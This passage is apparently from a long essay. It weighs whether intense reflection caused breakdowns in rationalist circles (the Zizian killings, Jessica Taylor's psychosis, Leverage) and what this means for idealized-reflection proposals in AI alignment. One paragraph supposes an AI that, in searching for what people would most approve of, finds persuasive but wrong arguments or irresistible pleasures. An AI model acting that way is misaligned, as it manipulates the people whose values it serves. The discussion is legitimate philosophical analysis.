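| 20 January 2025, Vermont | The border agent David Maland and a member of the group, in a shootout at a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder |

The Pennsylvania prosecutor doesn't think Michelle Zajko acted alone. He said that if she didn't fire the gun herself, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". But he conceded that investigators had no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). In court filings, Zajko has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

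Youngblut could face the death penalty. In July 2026 the defence complained that it had received little of the government's evidence after waiting 18 months (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). The defence also questioned whether officers had described the shooting accurately (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). On 28 September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the sharing of evidence herself, and set the next hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

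LaSota and Zajko have been in jail in Maryland since February 2025, when police arrested them and a third person on trespassing, gun and drug charges. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. ABC News lists no charges against her for the killings. In June a judge ordered an evaluation of her competence to stand trial in the federal case. She will now represent herself (Fenton 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

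### Did the doctrine lead to the violence?

Brennan thinks it did. On this account, rationalists tend to notice that society is badly wrong about something important, and some conclude that they had better work everything out for themselves. They admire "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to all its implications and acting on them, and "agency", which means pursuing your goals even if you have to break the rules. Most people will treat an argument for never giving in to threats as a puzzle, but someone who prizes both virtues may live by it. If she has also dropped the friends who would have objected, and is too tired to think straight, she may escalate the next time a landlord or a police officer seems to threaten her.

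Brennan calls any account of the group "inherently speculative", because the group has no former members to interview and its current members tend to avoid their old friends. But Brennan also writes that the interviews are "unequivocal" in showing that decision theory was the real reason for the violence. That claim is too strong, because people who knew the group can report what its members used to argue for, but not what someone was thinking during a fight the interviewees didn't see.

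Some evidence supports the weaker claim that the doctrine contributed. Members had argued for the doctrine at length for years before anyone died, and Mojave warned that it could get them killed or jailed. Brennan also points to Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to see how the group could have coerced him.

But the alleged crimes could have more familiar motives. Lind had been trying to evict his tenants before the attack on him. If Snyder did kill Lind, he killed the main witness in a criminal case, and silencing a witness is a motive that doesn't require decision theory. The Pennsylvania case fits Brennan's account least well. Zajko had been estranged from her parents, and her mother texted her an apology for the rift hours before both parents died. The apology wasn't a threat, so a rule about escalating under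 threat would hardly explain the killings, even if the prosecutor is right about who was responsible.

Many people have taken rationalist ideas seriously and come to no harm. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed because he believed the whole future depended on his learning to program. He learned, got his first programming job, and became less depressed. So grandiose beliefs don't have to end badly, at least when other people help turn them into ordinary tasks.

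### Settled in the wrong place

Whatever caused the violence, the Zizians' values are a different kind of problem from the breakdowns of Mill and some of Leverage's staff. The Zizians wrote long essays, defended their views coherently and carried out plans. Lack of sleep may well have impaired them, but they were motivated and seem to have known exactly what they valued.

LaSota's blog partly shows how values can harden. She once wrote that "good" and "right" refer to values "outside any single person", and called herself a villain. Later she wrote that her own values happened to match the word "good", and that she wouldn't let people who accept eating meat claim it. In her earlier view, she could have been wrong about what was good, but once she used her own values as the standard, she had no easy way to discover that they had gone wrong.

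A process of reflection can therefore settle and still go badly, and some of the checks in Yudkowsky's proposal would even favour such an outcome. Someone who never compromises could do very well on his tests for unpredictable and self-contradictory wishes. He also suggested giving more weight to strong, clear wishes. This makes sense if they are strong because people have thought carefully, but it also gives extra influence to anyone who has stopped listening to objections. A handful of extremists wouldn't decide the result for all of humanity, since most people have strong, clear wishes of their own, such as not to be killed. The danger would be greater in Christiano's version, where everything depends on one deliberator.

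Extreme values aren't always mistaken. Virginia hanged John Brown in 1859 after he tried to start a slave revolt. Many of his contemporaries thought he was a fanatic, but he was right about slavery. The way people now treat animals may appall future generations. So we can't tell that someone's reflection has failed just from how far they have moved from ordinary opinion or how firmly they hold their view.

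Someone who thinks most people have nongood cores that can never improve already has an explanation for almost any criticism. Mojave also saw no sign that bad results, such as the 2019 arrests, had made any of the protesters reconsider. An outlook like this is worrying even if some of its moral claims are true, because its false claims will survive as easily as its true ones. The moral reflection that Armstrong worried about could also stop too early, but there the person feels no urge to continue, whereas LaSota's theory gave people reasons to stop.

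A theory can distort someone's outlook in this way without leading to violence. The leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. Whenever members admired an outsider, he would find or invent some way that person exploited the weak. One former member told Brennan that this did more harm than anything else the group did, including pressuring people to take drugs, and that learning to trust people again took a long time. But the former member left and recovered, and could then see what the theory had done.

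### Jessica Taylor's psychosis

Jessica Taylor researched decision theory and AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. She turned down a job at Google to join in 2015 because she thought AI safety mattered more. In October 2017 she became psychotic. She described what happened in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which she wrote after reading Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage.

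Taylor had taken psychedelics to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she now calls "overly ambitious". She lost days of sleep. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she didn't move for fear of harming the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. Four years later she had not fully recovered.

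Taylor's ability to function collapsed, while at least one of her values survived. She kept still because she cared so much about not hurting anyone, but her judgement of which actions hurt people had gone wrong.

Even that judgement may not have failed completely. At one point Taylor had fantasies that a MIRI executive would have her assassinated, and she found herself applying her own research to whether to submit to someone with a gun, the same problem that the Zizians answered so drastically. But she writes that if someone had asked her to bet, she would have bet heavily against an assassination. In some sense, she still recognized that what terrified her was unlikely.

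Taylor thinks her surroundings contributed. As MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, much of the research became secret, and she was told not to ask colleagues what they were working on. Others discouraged her from publishing her estimate of when such AI would arrive, because discussing it might speed up AI development. She suggests it is unsurprising that, after more than a year of hearing that a blog post could help destroy the world, she came to think she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind. One person told her that she could doubt that such AI would come soon only if she believed she reasoned better than Yudkowsky, though Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject that argument.

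She knew of at least three other people in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. Another man, who had attended CFAR events, became paranoid about a demon he thought someone had put inside him, attacked a mental health worker and took her car. Taylor also mentions two suicides she connects with extreme guilt and attempts at mental self-improvement. Both people had associated with LaSota's circle, but their deaths are not among the six in the court cases. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and we can't tell from an acquaintance's brief mention what part, if any, the group's ideas played.

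Taylor argues that Leverage handled strange ideas better than people around MIRI did. Leverage staff could openly discuss whether one person's mind might plant something harmful in another's, while people around MIRI who raised the possibility were called crazy, became isolated as a result, and got worse. She may be right that isolation made things worse for her. But open discussion at Leverage also helped persuade colleagues that they were infecting one another, so openness isn't obviously safer. It probably matters more whether anyone in the discussion is calm enough to doubt the idea without dismissing the person who has it.

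### What others said about the causes

The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger. He argued that Taylor blamed MIRI and CFAR too much and played down the influence of an informal circle she had spent time with. Its members saw ordinary society and the rationalist institutions as deeply corrupt. By his account, they tried to free themselves from this corruption through intense conversations and sometimes psychedelics.

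Alexander then spoke to the man he had placed at the centre of this circle. They agreed that several related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the movement's social network, but the man disputed the explanation of what had caused them.

Taylor's account is partly compatible with Alexander's. She writes that she was working with a critic of MIRI's leaders at the time, and she too tried to split off a group from CFAR because she considered CFAR corrupt. She still thinks she was right about the corruption but regrets many of the things she did next.

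People can also disagree about which group supplied Taylor's fears and still agree on why she became ill. Psychotic people often build delusions from whatever is on their minds, so a researcher who spends her days thinking about the end of the world may well come to believe that she is causing it. That could explain why Taylor feared destroying the world when someone else might have feared the police. It wouldn't explain why she became psychotic when most people around her, who had heard the same warnings, did not. Psychedelics and several nights without sleep can each help bring on psychosis, and both would have been dangerous for her in either group.

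Taylor describes the experience as enormously painful but says she has grown from it and now finds it easier to relate to other people. Her positive view of the experience is more convincing than that of someone whose theory leaves no room for regret, because she can also list what went wrong, including her own mistakes. Still, this doesn't show that the breakdown was worth it, or that she needed to become psychotic to learn what she learned.

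## Was reflection the cause of these breakdowns?

Jessica Taylor was trying to repair her own mind when she became psychotic in 2017, but she had also taken psychedelics and lost days of sleep. Most of the other breakdowns also had several possible causes. Reflection caused a breakdown if the person would have stayed well, or been less ill, had they reflected less and everything else been the same. We can't observe what would have happened, so we have to compare people who did some of these things but not others.

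Some of the complications, such as lack of sleep, may be part of how reflection causes harm. Brennan describes trainers at Leverage who put colleagues through six-hour sessions and then couldn't sleep, because their own sessions had given them panic attacks. If one of those trainers fell ill, lack of sleep might be the immediate cause, but the sessions would have caused the lack of sleep. A retreat timetable that allows only five hours in bed is a separate cause, because the organizers could change it without changing the meditation.

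### Six rival causes

| Rival cause | Where it appears | What would separate it from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Taylor, the Zizians, some meditators on retreat, some Leverage trainers | The same practice with a full night's sleep |
| Drugs | Taylor, Black Lotus, the psychedelic studies | Members of the same circle who took none |
| Isolation | Silent retreats, Leverage, the Zizians | The same hours of practice at home and on retreat |
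| Dependence on a group or leader for housing or income | Leverage above all | Members who had somewhere else to go |
| Earlier illness | About a third of the 60 meditators in the 2017 interviews, one of the first five est cases | Health records from before people began |
| Selection of people in crisis | est and the Forum, some rationalist groups | Random assignment, or a waiting list of people who also wanted to join |

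Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 students with insomnia to an online sleep treatment or to their usual care. The treated students slept better and had less paranoia and fewer hallucinations. The effects on paranoia and hallucinations were small, but probably few of the students were as short of sleep as Taylor was.

Drugs are harder to assess because people choose whether to take them. According to *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, the share of new schizophrenia cases in Ontario associated with problem cannabis use rose from 1.6 per cent in 2006 to 9.6 per cent in 2022, and was much higher among young men. Most new cases therefore had no such link, though these figures may not apply to a circle of friends who use drugs heavily.

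Leverage is the clearest case of dependence. Its researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organization handled their meals, transport and even their mail. Some were helpless when they left. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, and that it matters a great deal whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. That is plausible, but the people who felt secure may also have been healthier when they arrived.

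Recruitment may also explain some of the breakdowns. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's essays appeal most to people with serious problems, because the essays appear to promise a way of thinking that will solve all your problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. A group of such people would have more breakdowns than average even if its activities were harmless. Mike Blume arrived in a similar state and got better, so people who start out this way don't always break down.

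John Stuart Mill's crisis involved few of these factors. He wasn't on a retreat, nobody had recruited him into a group, and he doesn't mention drugs, though he did work in his father's office. His case suggests that someone can lose motivation while reflecting even when most of the other pressures are absent. But we have only his own account, and he was already in low spirits when he asked himself whether achieving all his aims would make him happy.

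### How many cases would have happened anyway?

Some people in any large group will become psychotic, whatever the group does. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined 44 estimates and arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. The expected number of cases in a community is

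people × years × rate

For 1,000 people over five years, that is 1,000 × 5 × 26.6/100,000, or about 1.3 cases.

Rates vary widely around this average by place, age and method of counting. The rates that Jongsma and colleagues collected run from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States, which would mean 0.3 to 4.5 cases in the same community. In one study of six countries, the rate was 44.2 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. For psychoses that aren't part of a mood disorder, studies using whole-population registers gave a combined rate of 90.9, compared with 17.4 for studies that counted people when they first came for help.

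The most relevant figures for Californian rationalists come from *Incidence and Presentation of First-Episode Psychosis in a Population-Based Sample* (Simon, Coleman and colleagues, 2017), which used records from five American healthcare systems, including one in Northern California. After reading a sample of the records to exclude mistaken diagnoses, the researchers estimated 86 new cases per 100,000 people a year at ages 15 to 29 and 46 at ages 30 to 59. Their estimates include cases that doctors attributed to recreational drugs, which Jongsma and colleagues' headline figure leaves out, so they are a better comparison for a circle in which some people took psychedelics.

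| People followed for five years | International average (26.6) | American, aged 30–59 (46) | American, aged 15–29 (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 21.5 |

Canadian data for young adults are similar. Among people in Ontario born between 1990 and 1994, 1.32 per cent had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder by the age of 30, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *the incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*. Figures in the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* imply that a little under 0.5 per cent already had a diagnosis by 20. That leaves about 8.5 new cases per 1,000 people during their twenties, or slightly more than four per 1,000 every five years. Among people aged 14 to 20, the rate rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 over the study period, though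 better detection may explain part of the increase.

Taylor knew of at least three other people in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, making four including her. If all four were new cases of psychosis and cases occur independently, the chance of seeing four or more depends on how many we expect. It is about 5 per cent if we expect 1.3 cases. If the circle consists of 1,000 people in their twenties, we expect 4.3 cases and the chance is about 62 per cent, so four would not be surprising. For a circle of 150 people of that age, the chance is under half a per cent.

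So the answer depends mainly on how many people belong to the circle, and nobody has a list. Taylor's description suggests a small one, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But people go into psychiatric hospitals for reasons other than psychosis, such as severe depression, and someone having a second psychotic episode isn't a new case.

Selective reporting could make the risk look lower or higher than it is. People hide psychotic episodes, and if only half become known, four known cases mean about eight real ones. But among a hundred communities of 1,000 people, all with the average risk, about five would have four or more cases within five years by chance, and people would write essays about those five. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects something similar, that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, but dysfunctional in more interesting ways.

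The calculation is almost useless for Leverage. Even at the higher American rate, 45 people would have only 0.3 cases in eight years, so having no diagnosed psychosis there is unsurprising whether or not its methods were dangerous. Its former staff mostly describe panic, pain and exhaustion, which are far more common than psychosis and need their own base rates. If someone did prove that a community had more cases than expected, the excess could still come from its members' drug use or from who joined.

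### Beliefs or social conditions?

Brennan reports that many academics who write about abusive groups treat the members' beliefs as secondary. In their view, the harm comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader, and the beliefs are rationalizations. Most of the ten people Brennan interviewed stressed that their own groups were different. They agreed that isolation had made things worse but thought the beliefs were the core of the problem.

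Brennan's summary may overstate how much the scholars agree. Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people who had been through Chinese Communist "thought reform" in the 1950s, listed eight features of such environments. They include control over what people can hear and say, but also a doctrine that nobody may question and pressure to trust that doctrine over one's own experience.

Brennan's interviewees know things about their groups that no outside scholar does. They may still be wrong about causes, since people asked to explain their own behaviour tend to offer whatever reason sounds plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. Someone who joined a group for its ideas may also find it easier to believe that she followed a bad argument than that her friends wore her down.

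The cases give mixed evidence. Former Leverage researchers told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst teams everyone was both victim and perpetrator. A manipulative leader doesn't explain this well, though colleagues can isolate and exhaust one another without anyone planning it. Black Lotus fits the scholars' view better. Brennan thinks the camp would have been fine without its leader, and one member still cherishes what happened there when he was away. The members presumably kept their beliefs during his absences, so the beliefs alone probably don't explain the harm.

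Beliefs and social pressure often reinforce each other. When a follower objected to something the Black Lotus leader had done, he would discuss it with several others and send only those who took his side to talk to her. She never heard from the ones who agreed with her, so his view seemed more reasonable than it was. He also persuaded some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Anyone who also believed that only consequences matter could then conclude that no amount of time or money was too much to spend on him. Removing either the belief or the pressure might have prevented much of the harm.

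Neither is usually enough by itself. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, defer heavily to more experienced members, and Brennan thinks the worst result is poorly thought-out opinions about charities. Plenty of people live with their colleagues and work exhausting hours for a domineering boss without starting to fear demons.

Taylor's case shows how hard it is to settle the question for even one person. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she rejects the idea that the main thing wrong with Leverage or MIRI was that they were cults, because that explanation makes what happened seem much worse than what could happen at a normal company. After Scott Alexander blamed her breakdown on one man's influence, she disputed his explanation in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. Both were explaining the same few months of her life,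 and nobody could observe how those months would have gone under different conditions.

### Groups that looked inward and groups that looked outward

Brennan asked interviewees about daily life in their groups. People from troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you would let your comrades down. People from groups that turned out well, such as Benton House, the early rationalist group house where Blume lived, remembered learning to drive, playing games that tested their judgement, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, the team that started the cryptocurrency Reserve did better than the teams that spent whole days analysing one another.

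Comparing the teams within Leverage is more informative than comparing Benton House with Black Lotus, which differed in almost every respect, because the Leverage teams had the same founder and worked for the same organization.

Brennan argues that an outside goal keeps beliefs realistic. A team's program either runs or doesn't, whatever the team thinks of itself. A conversation about feelings has no such test, and after five hours even a tiny conflict can seem profoundly important and impossible to solve.

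This hypothesis is sensible, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. Brennan asked people to recall groups whose fate everyone already knew, and unhappy people may remember the worst conversations best. The causation could also run the other way, since a group may talk more because it is falling apart. Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who fitted badly from team to team, so some teams may have collected people who were already struggling. Outside work also brings contact with outsiders and perhaps a reason to keep regular hours, and either could protect people.

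There are exceptions. Black Lotus existed partly to build things at a festival, and one member discovered there that he was good at running a team of a dozen people, but the camp still harmed people. CFAR worked on psychology, but Brennan doesn't think its problems came close to Leverage's. It mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. The Stanford encounter groups all examined their own members, but confrontational leaders produced far more casualties than caring ones. How long people look inward, and who pushes them to do it, may matter more than whether they do it at all.

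Leverage often moved people between teams, which could in principle allow a better test. If the same researchers got worse when they joined a psychology team and recovered when they left it, differences between the people on each team couldn't explain the pattern. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Examples | Causal claim it can support |
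|---|---|---|
| Trials | Choosing posters, one session of meditation, est in prison | This exercise changed this outcome, on average, for as long as the researchers looked |
| Surveys | Meditators and users of psychedelics | None alone; they show how common problems are and what tends to accompany them |
| Interviews | The 60 meditators, Brennan's ten interviewees | The practice probably contributed for some people, and this is how it may have happened |
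| Single cases | Mill, Taylor | A person who is reflecting can break down in this way |

Trials give the strongest evidence of cause, but they have tested only mild versions of reflection, such as giving reasons for choosing a poster. The Stanford study comes closest to testing something intense, and it supports the claim that aggressive leadership harmed some students.

Interviews and case reports cover the intense practices but rarely rule out the other possible causes. They are most convincing for people like the meditators in the 2017 study whose problems came back when they resumed practice. For these people, meditation is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

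At Leverage, several people fell ill after particular sessions, and this happened repeatedly. This evidence is similar but less systematic, and it supports the claim that the sessions contributed to the harm. But many of those sessions were bodywork, and the staff had heard beforehand which symptoms to expect. The evidence about the Zizians is weaker still, because outsiders cannot separate the effects of their sleep practices from those of their moral reasoning.

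Intensive meditation and confrontational groups, the practices with the strongest evidence of harm, are not much like sitting down to think about one's values.

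## Do breakdowns in real people count against an idealized process?

A defender of idealized reflection can believe everything Jessica Taylor and the former Leverage staff say about their breakdowns and still think it irrelevant. The proposals concern what people would want in good conditions, without the drugs, exhaustion, isolation and false beliefs present in these cases. The conclusions these people reached were therefore never supposed to count.

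A feather falls more slowly than a hammer in air, but this doesn't count against the claim that they would fall together in a vacuum. The argument works because a physicist can remove the air without first deciding how fast the feather should fall. To make the same argument about minds, a defender of idealized reflection has to say what makes reflection go wrong without first deciding what people should end up valuing.

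Much of this is easy. We can measure sleep and test for drugs. Taylor's belief that she had destroyed parts of the world was false whatever anyone thinks about ethics, and so was the young man's belief that his meditation retreat was a set-up. Excluding reflection that depends on such errors removes most of the worst cases, which counts in the defender's favor.

John Stuart Mill is harder to exclude. He had no delusions when he lost interest in his reforms. The defender could exclude him because he was in low spirits, but someone who thinks people care too much about worldly success might say that his low spirits let him see the truth. To call his state an illness rather than a discovery, we need a view of how much a healthy person cares about things, which is one of the questions reflection was supposed to answer.

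### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch thinks this difficulty goes deeper. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he discusses theories on which something is good for you because an improved version of you would want it. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. You charge the battery because you want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the right time, you would have no such reason to charge the battery, because a run-down watch would be right too. Similarly, if your attitudes determine what is good for you, it is unclear why your rested attitudes should count but not your exhausted ones.

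Sobel replies that a subjectivist, someone who thinks that people's desires determine what is good for them, has a good reason to idealize. If you want to marry your high-school sweetheart and don't know that the two of you would be miserable, you want a different marriage from the one you would get. With better information, your desire would be about the marriage you would actually have. Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. You might have them clean their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. You can do all this without an opinion about which flavour they should prefer.

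He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since critics complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply justifies correcting mistakes about what an option would be like. It is less helpful when someone understands the options perfectly but has stopped wanting any of them. A taster could know how each ice cream tastes and not care which one she gets. If she is depressed, we would want to wait until she recovers and ask again, but the reason can't be that she is misinformed. So Sobel can exclude Taylor's delusions much more easily than Mill's loss of interest.

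Enoch concedes that his objection also has less force against people who, like Brandt, want to replace ordinary talk of value with something clearer. AI designers could avoid the objection by treating the idealized person's conclusions as evidence about what is good. They would then have an excellent reason to exclude exhausted people, but they would also need some reason to think the remaining people are reliable.

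### A wise self or a broken one?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes ideal-adviser views seriously, imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though they aren't conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to anyone less intelligent. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

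Galaxy Joe isn't tired, drugged, lonely or misinformed, so he passes every test the defender can state without relying on values. But we can't tell whether he has discovered something wonderful or gone mad.

We might let people decide, as they are now, which kinds of change to trust, but their preferences about that may conflict too. It also isn't obvious that their current opinions about procedures should overrule everything else they care about. Suppose a novel that contains no errors turns most altruistic readers into egoists. Someone who approves of reading widely might reasonably make an exception for this book because she cares about other people now. If she read it and became an egoist, she would say that her earlier reluctance had been fear of the truth.

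Alternatively, other copies of Joe could check each step. But if ten copies think about a step for a thousand years, a hundred copies could check their work for longer, and there is no natural place to stop. In reply to Carlsmith, one reader suggests idealizing in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. That seems sensible for obvious improvements, such as giving people more time and removing immediate dangers. It is less reassuring after many steps, because people can approve of each stage of a gradual decline.

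Carlsmith concludes that imagined selves can advise us, but we have to choose which to listen to. He would trust a good deal in the advice of a "ghost" of himself that could travel anywhere and see other people's lives up close but was no more intelligent than he is. He would trust his advisers less as they became stranger. On this view, breakdowns in real people matter because they are part of the little evidence we have about which ways of changing a mind produce good advisers.

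### Better conditions can also be stranger

Idealization removes some things, but it also adds centuries of thought, vast knowledge and perhaps new abilities. Nobody's judgement developed under those conditions. The comparison with a vacuum fails here, because physicists remove the air without changing the feather.

Wei Dai, who doubted that human values sit in a broad basin of attraction, has a more general worry that human values probably have weaknesses similar to those of machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and an attacker can make them misidentify a picture with tiny changes to it. For example, suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and find that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. You have to decide whether you may ever switch the game off. Keeping it running isn't automatically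 the safe choice, because the computer might do far more good running something else.

An AI could make these failures more likely even if it were trying to help. If it searches for whatever people would most strongly approve of, it may find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, or pleasures that people can't resist. It might also give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas can't keep up.

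In the discussion that followed, one researcher thought the comparison with machine learning went too far, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those of our ancestors. Another trusted gut feelings more than reflection, arguing that if your theory requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, your horror at the idea is a useful safety check. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He thinks intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can be wrong in the same direction, as they often are when people believe what suits them.

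The meditators' experiences give some support to both sides. Ordinary fear saved the man whose "energy" led him to a balcony, but it misled the woman who became paranoid on retreat.

Wei Dai's proposed remedy is to simulate people in familiar, safe and supportive surroundings, with others for company. They could take on new ideas and experiences when they felt ready, and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate them. An AI would aim at whatever these people would value in reflective equilibrium. Since simulating them would take too much computing power at first, the AI would begin by learning from real people, then work out the simulated people's values directly once it could. If the real people's values had become corrupted by then, the AI would still have the simulated people's values to rely on.

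One critic objected that sheltered people may misjudge what they haven't lived through. The writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Paul Christiano replied that the simulated people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. The critic accepted this, but added that they might still avoid experiences as unpleasant as waterboarding, even when real people needed to know about them. The simulated people might also behave differently if they guessed they were in a simulation.

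Specifying a supportive setting would remove several likely causes of the human breakdowns, so it is better than leaving the setting unspecified. But someone has to decide what counts as supportive. Leverage's staff cared about one another and spent hours helping colleagues through emergencies, and a meditation teacher may sincerely support a student by telling her to continue. The designers would have to choose between kinds of support that lead to different values, so a milder form of the circularity remains.

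### The architect who stopped wanting her own firm

Suppose Ines, a thirty-year-old architect, wants above all to run her own firm. She starts meditating because she sleeps badly, and goes on longer and longer retreats. At thirty-six she is still a good architect, but she no longer wants to run anything. She goes home at five and is glad she changed. If someone had described this future to her at thirty, she would never have started meditating.

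The philosopher L. A. Paul would call this a transformative experience if it changed Ines's core preferences and taught her something she couldn't have learned otherwise. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines that all your friends have become vampires and love it. They say that they would never go back and that you can't understand why until you join them. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should, because they now have vampires' preferences. Ines's meditation teachers may be equally sincere when they tell her that she won't miss her ambition, but their sincerity doesn't settle her choice either.

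Critics think other people's reports can be more useful than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box, devised by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, that everyone enjoys looking into though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. But looking into the box needn't change what people count as enjoyable, whereas meditation changed the standard by which Ines judges her life. Paul suggests basing such choices on whether you want to discover who you will become. Following that suggestion respects Ines's right to choose at thirty, but we can't use it when she is thirty-six to judge whether the change was good for her.

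Richard Pettigrew would give both versions of Ines a say. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he says he developed his view after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them, so it owes something to the future selves who will live with the results, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices.

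To see how this works, suppose that without meditation Ines would go on wanting the firm and would always rate that life at 7 out of 10. Her earlier self rates the meditating life at 2, and her later self rates it at 9. If *w* is the weight on the earlier self, the meditating life is worth

2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

This is more than 7 only if *w* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Meditation is therefore the better choice if the earlier self gets a quarter of the weight, but not if it gets a third. Pettigrew admits that his account allows different weights, so it doesn't settle which option she should choose.

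According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people, and that those selves' ratings may not be comparable. The second objection is especially serious if reflection can damage someone. If meditation has left Ines content with everything, she might give a 9 to almost any life, even one in which she had lost all her friends, so her rating would depend more on her mood than on how her life was going.

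Some people would reject their later selves. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Ines at thirty might feel the same way about her later self, who goes home at five. But if we always let the earlier self reject the later one, nobody could outgrow a bad ideal.

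Agnes Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) begins with a dilemma about how people acquire values. If your new values continue your old ones, you haven't really changed, and if they don't, it is hard to see how you could have created them yourself. Callard answers that people can acquire values through aspiration. An aspirant already has some sense of a value and knows that this sense is imperfect. According to Schweitzer Online's description of her book, the aspirant can't settle the conflict between her old and new outlooks by deliberating, and instead works to see the world in a new way. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, argues that Callard's aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no real desire to do it.

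If Ines had suspected at thirty that ambition was narrowing her life, and had meditated in order to care about other things, she would have been an aspirant, and the change would have been at least partly her own work. But she meditated to sleep better, so her loss of ambition looks more like value drift. The change may still be good, but her earlier self did nothing to endorse it. Callard's view also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to calculate the result of reflection from a person's present values. If people come to understand some values only through years of effort, the calculation has to include those years and everything that could go wrong in them.

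Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, offers the most useful test, though he devised it for dementia. He describes a Ms. Bell, who once cared deeply about keeping heirlooms in the family and now happily gives them away. Usually we should go by a person's current values, because she has revised the old ones. But if Ms. Bell can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered to her, she hasn't changed her mind about them, and her carers should still give her old value some weight, along with her present pleasure in giving. By contrast, a contented father who once wanted to stay single may find his old outlook alien, but he can still see what appealed to him about it, so he has changed his mind.

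We can apply this to Ines by asking her why anyone would want to run a firm. If she talks about the pleasure of seeing a building go up exactly as she imagined it, and then explains why she prefers her evenings, she has revised her values. Her earlier self's refusal shouldn't overrule her. If she instead says it all seems very far away, and says the same about her sister's illness, we have grounds to doubt that she gave up her ambition for a reason, and her gladness shouldn't settle the matter.

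The test is attractive for idealized reflection because it depends on what a person can still understand and doesn't require her to keep any particular value, which partly answers the charge of circularity. But it assumes that changes people can explain deserve more respect than changes they can't, which some contemplative traditions might dispute. It can also be too lenient, since someone with an elaborate false theory could give a fluent account of her old values and explain each of them away. The test would therefore have to be combined with a check on her factual beliefs.

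### The four conditions after the human cases

Breakdowns in real people raise the burden of proof for anyone who assumes that an idealized reflector would keep functioning, but they don't show that a rested, sober person with good company would eventually break down. Some people meditate for decades without serious trouble. But nobody has observed reflection that lasts longer than a human lifetime. Anyone who relies on a deliberator that thinks for a thousand years should explain what would keep it sane, since the usual safeguards of teachers, experience and sincere colleagues have all failed some people.

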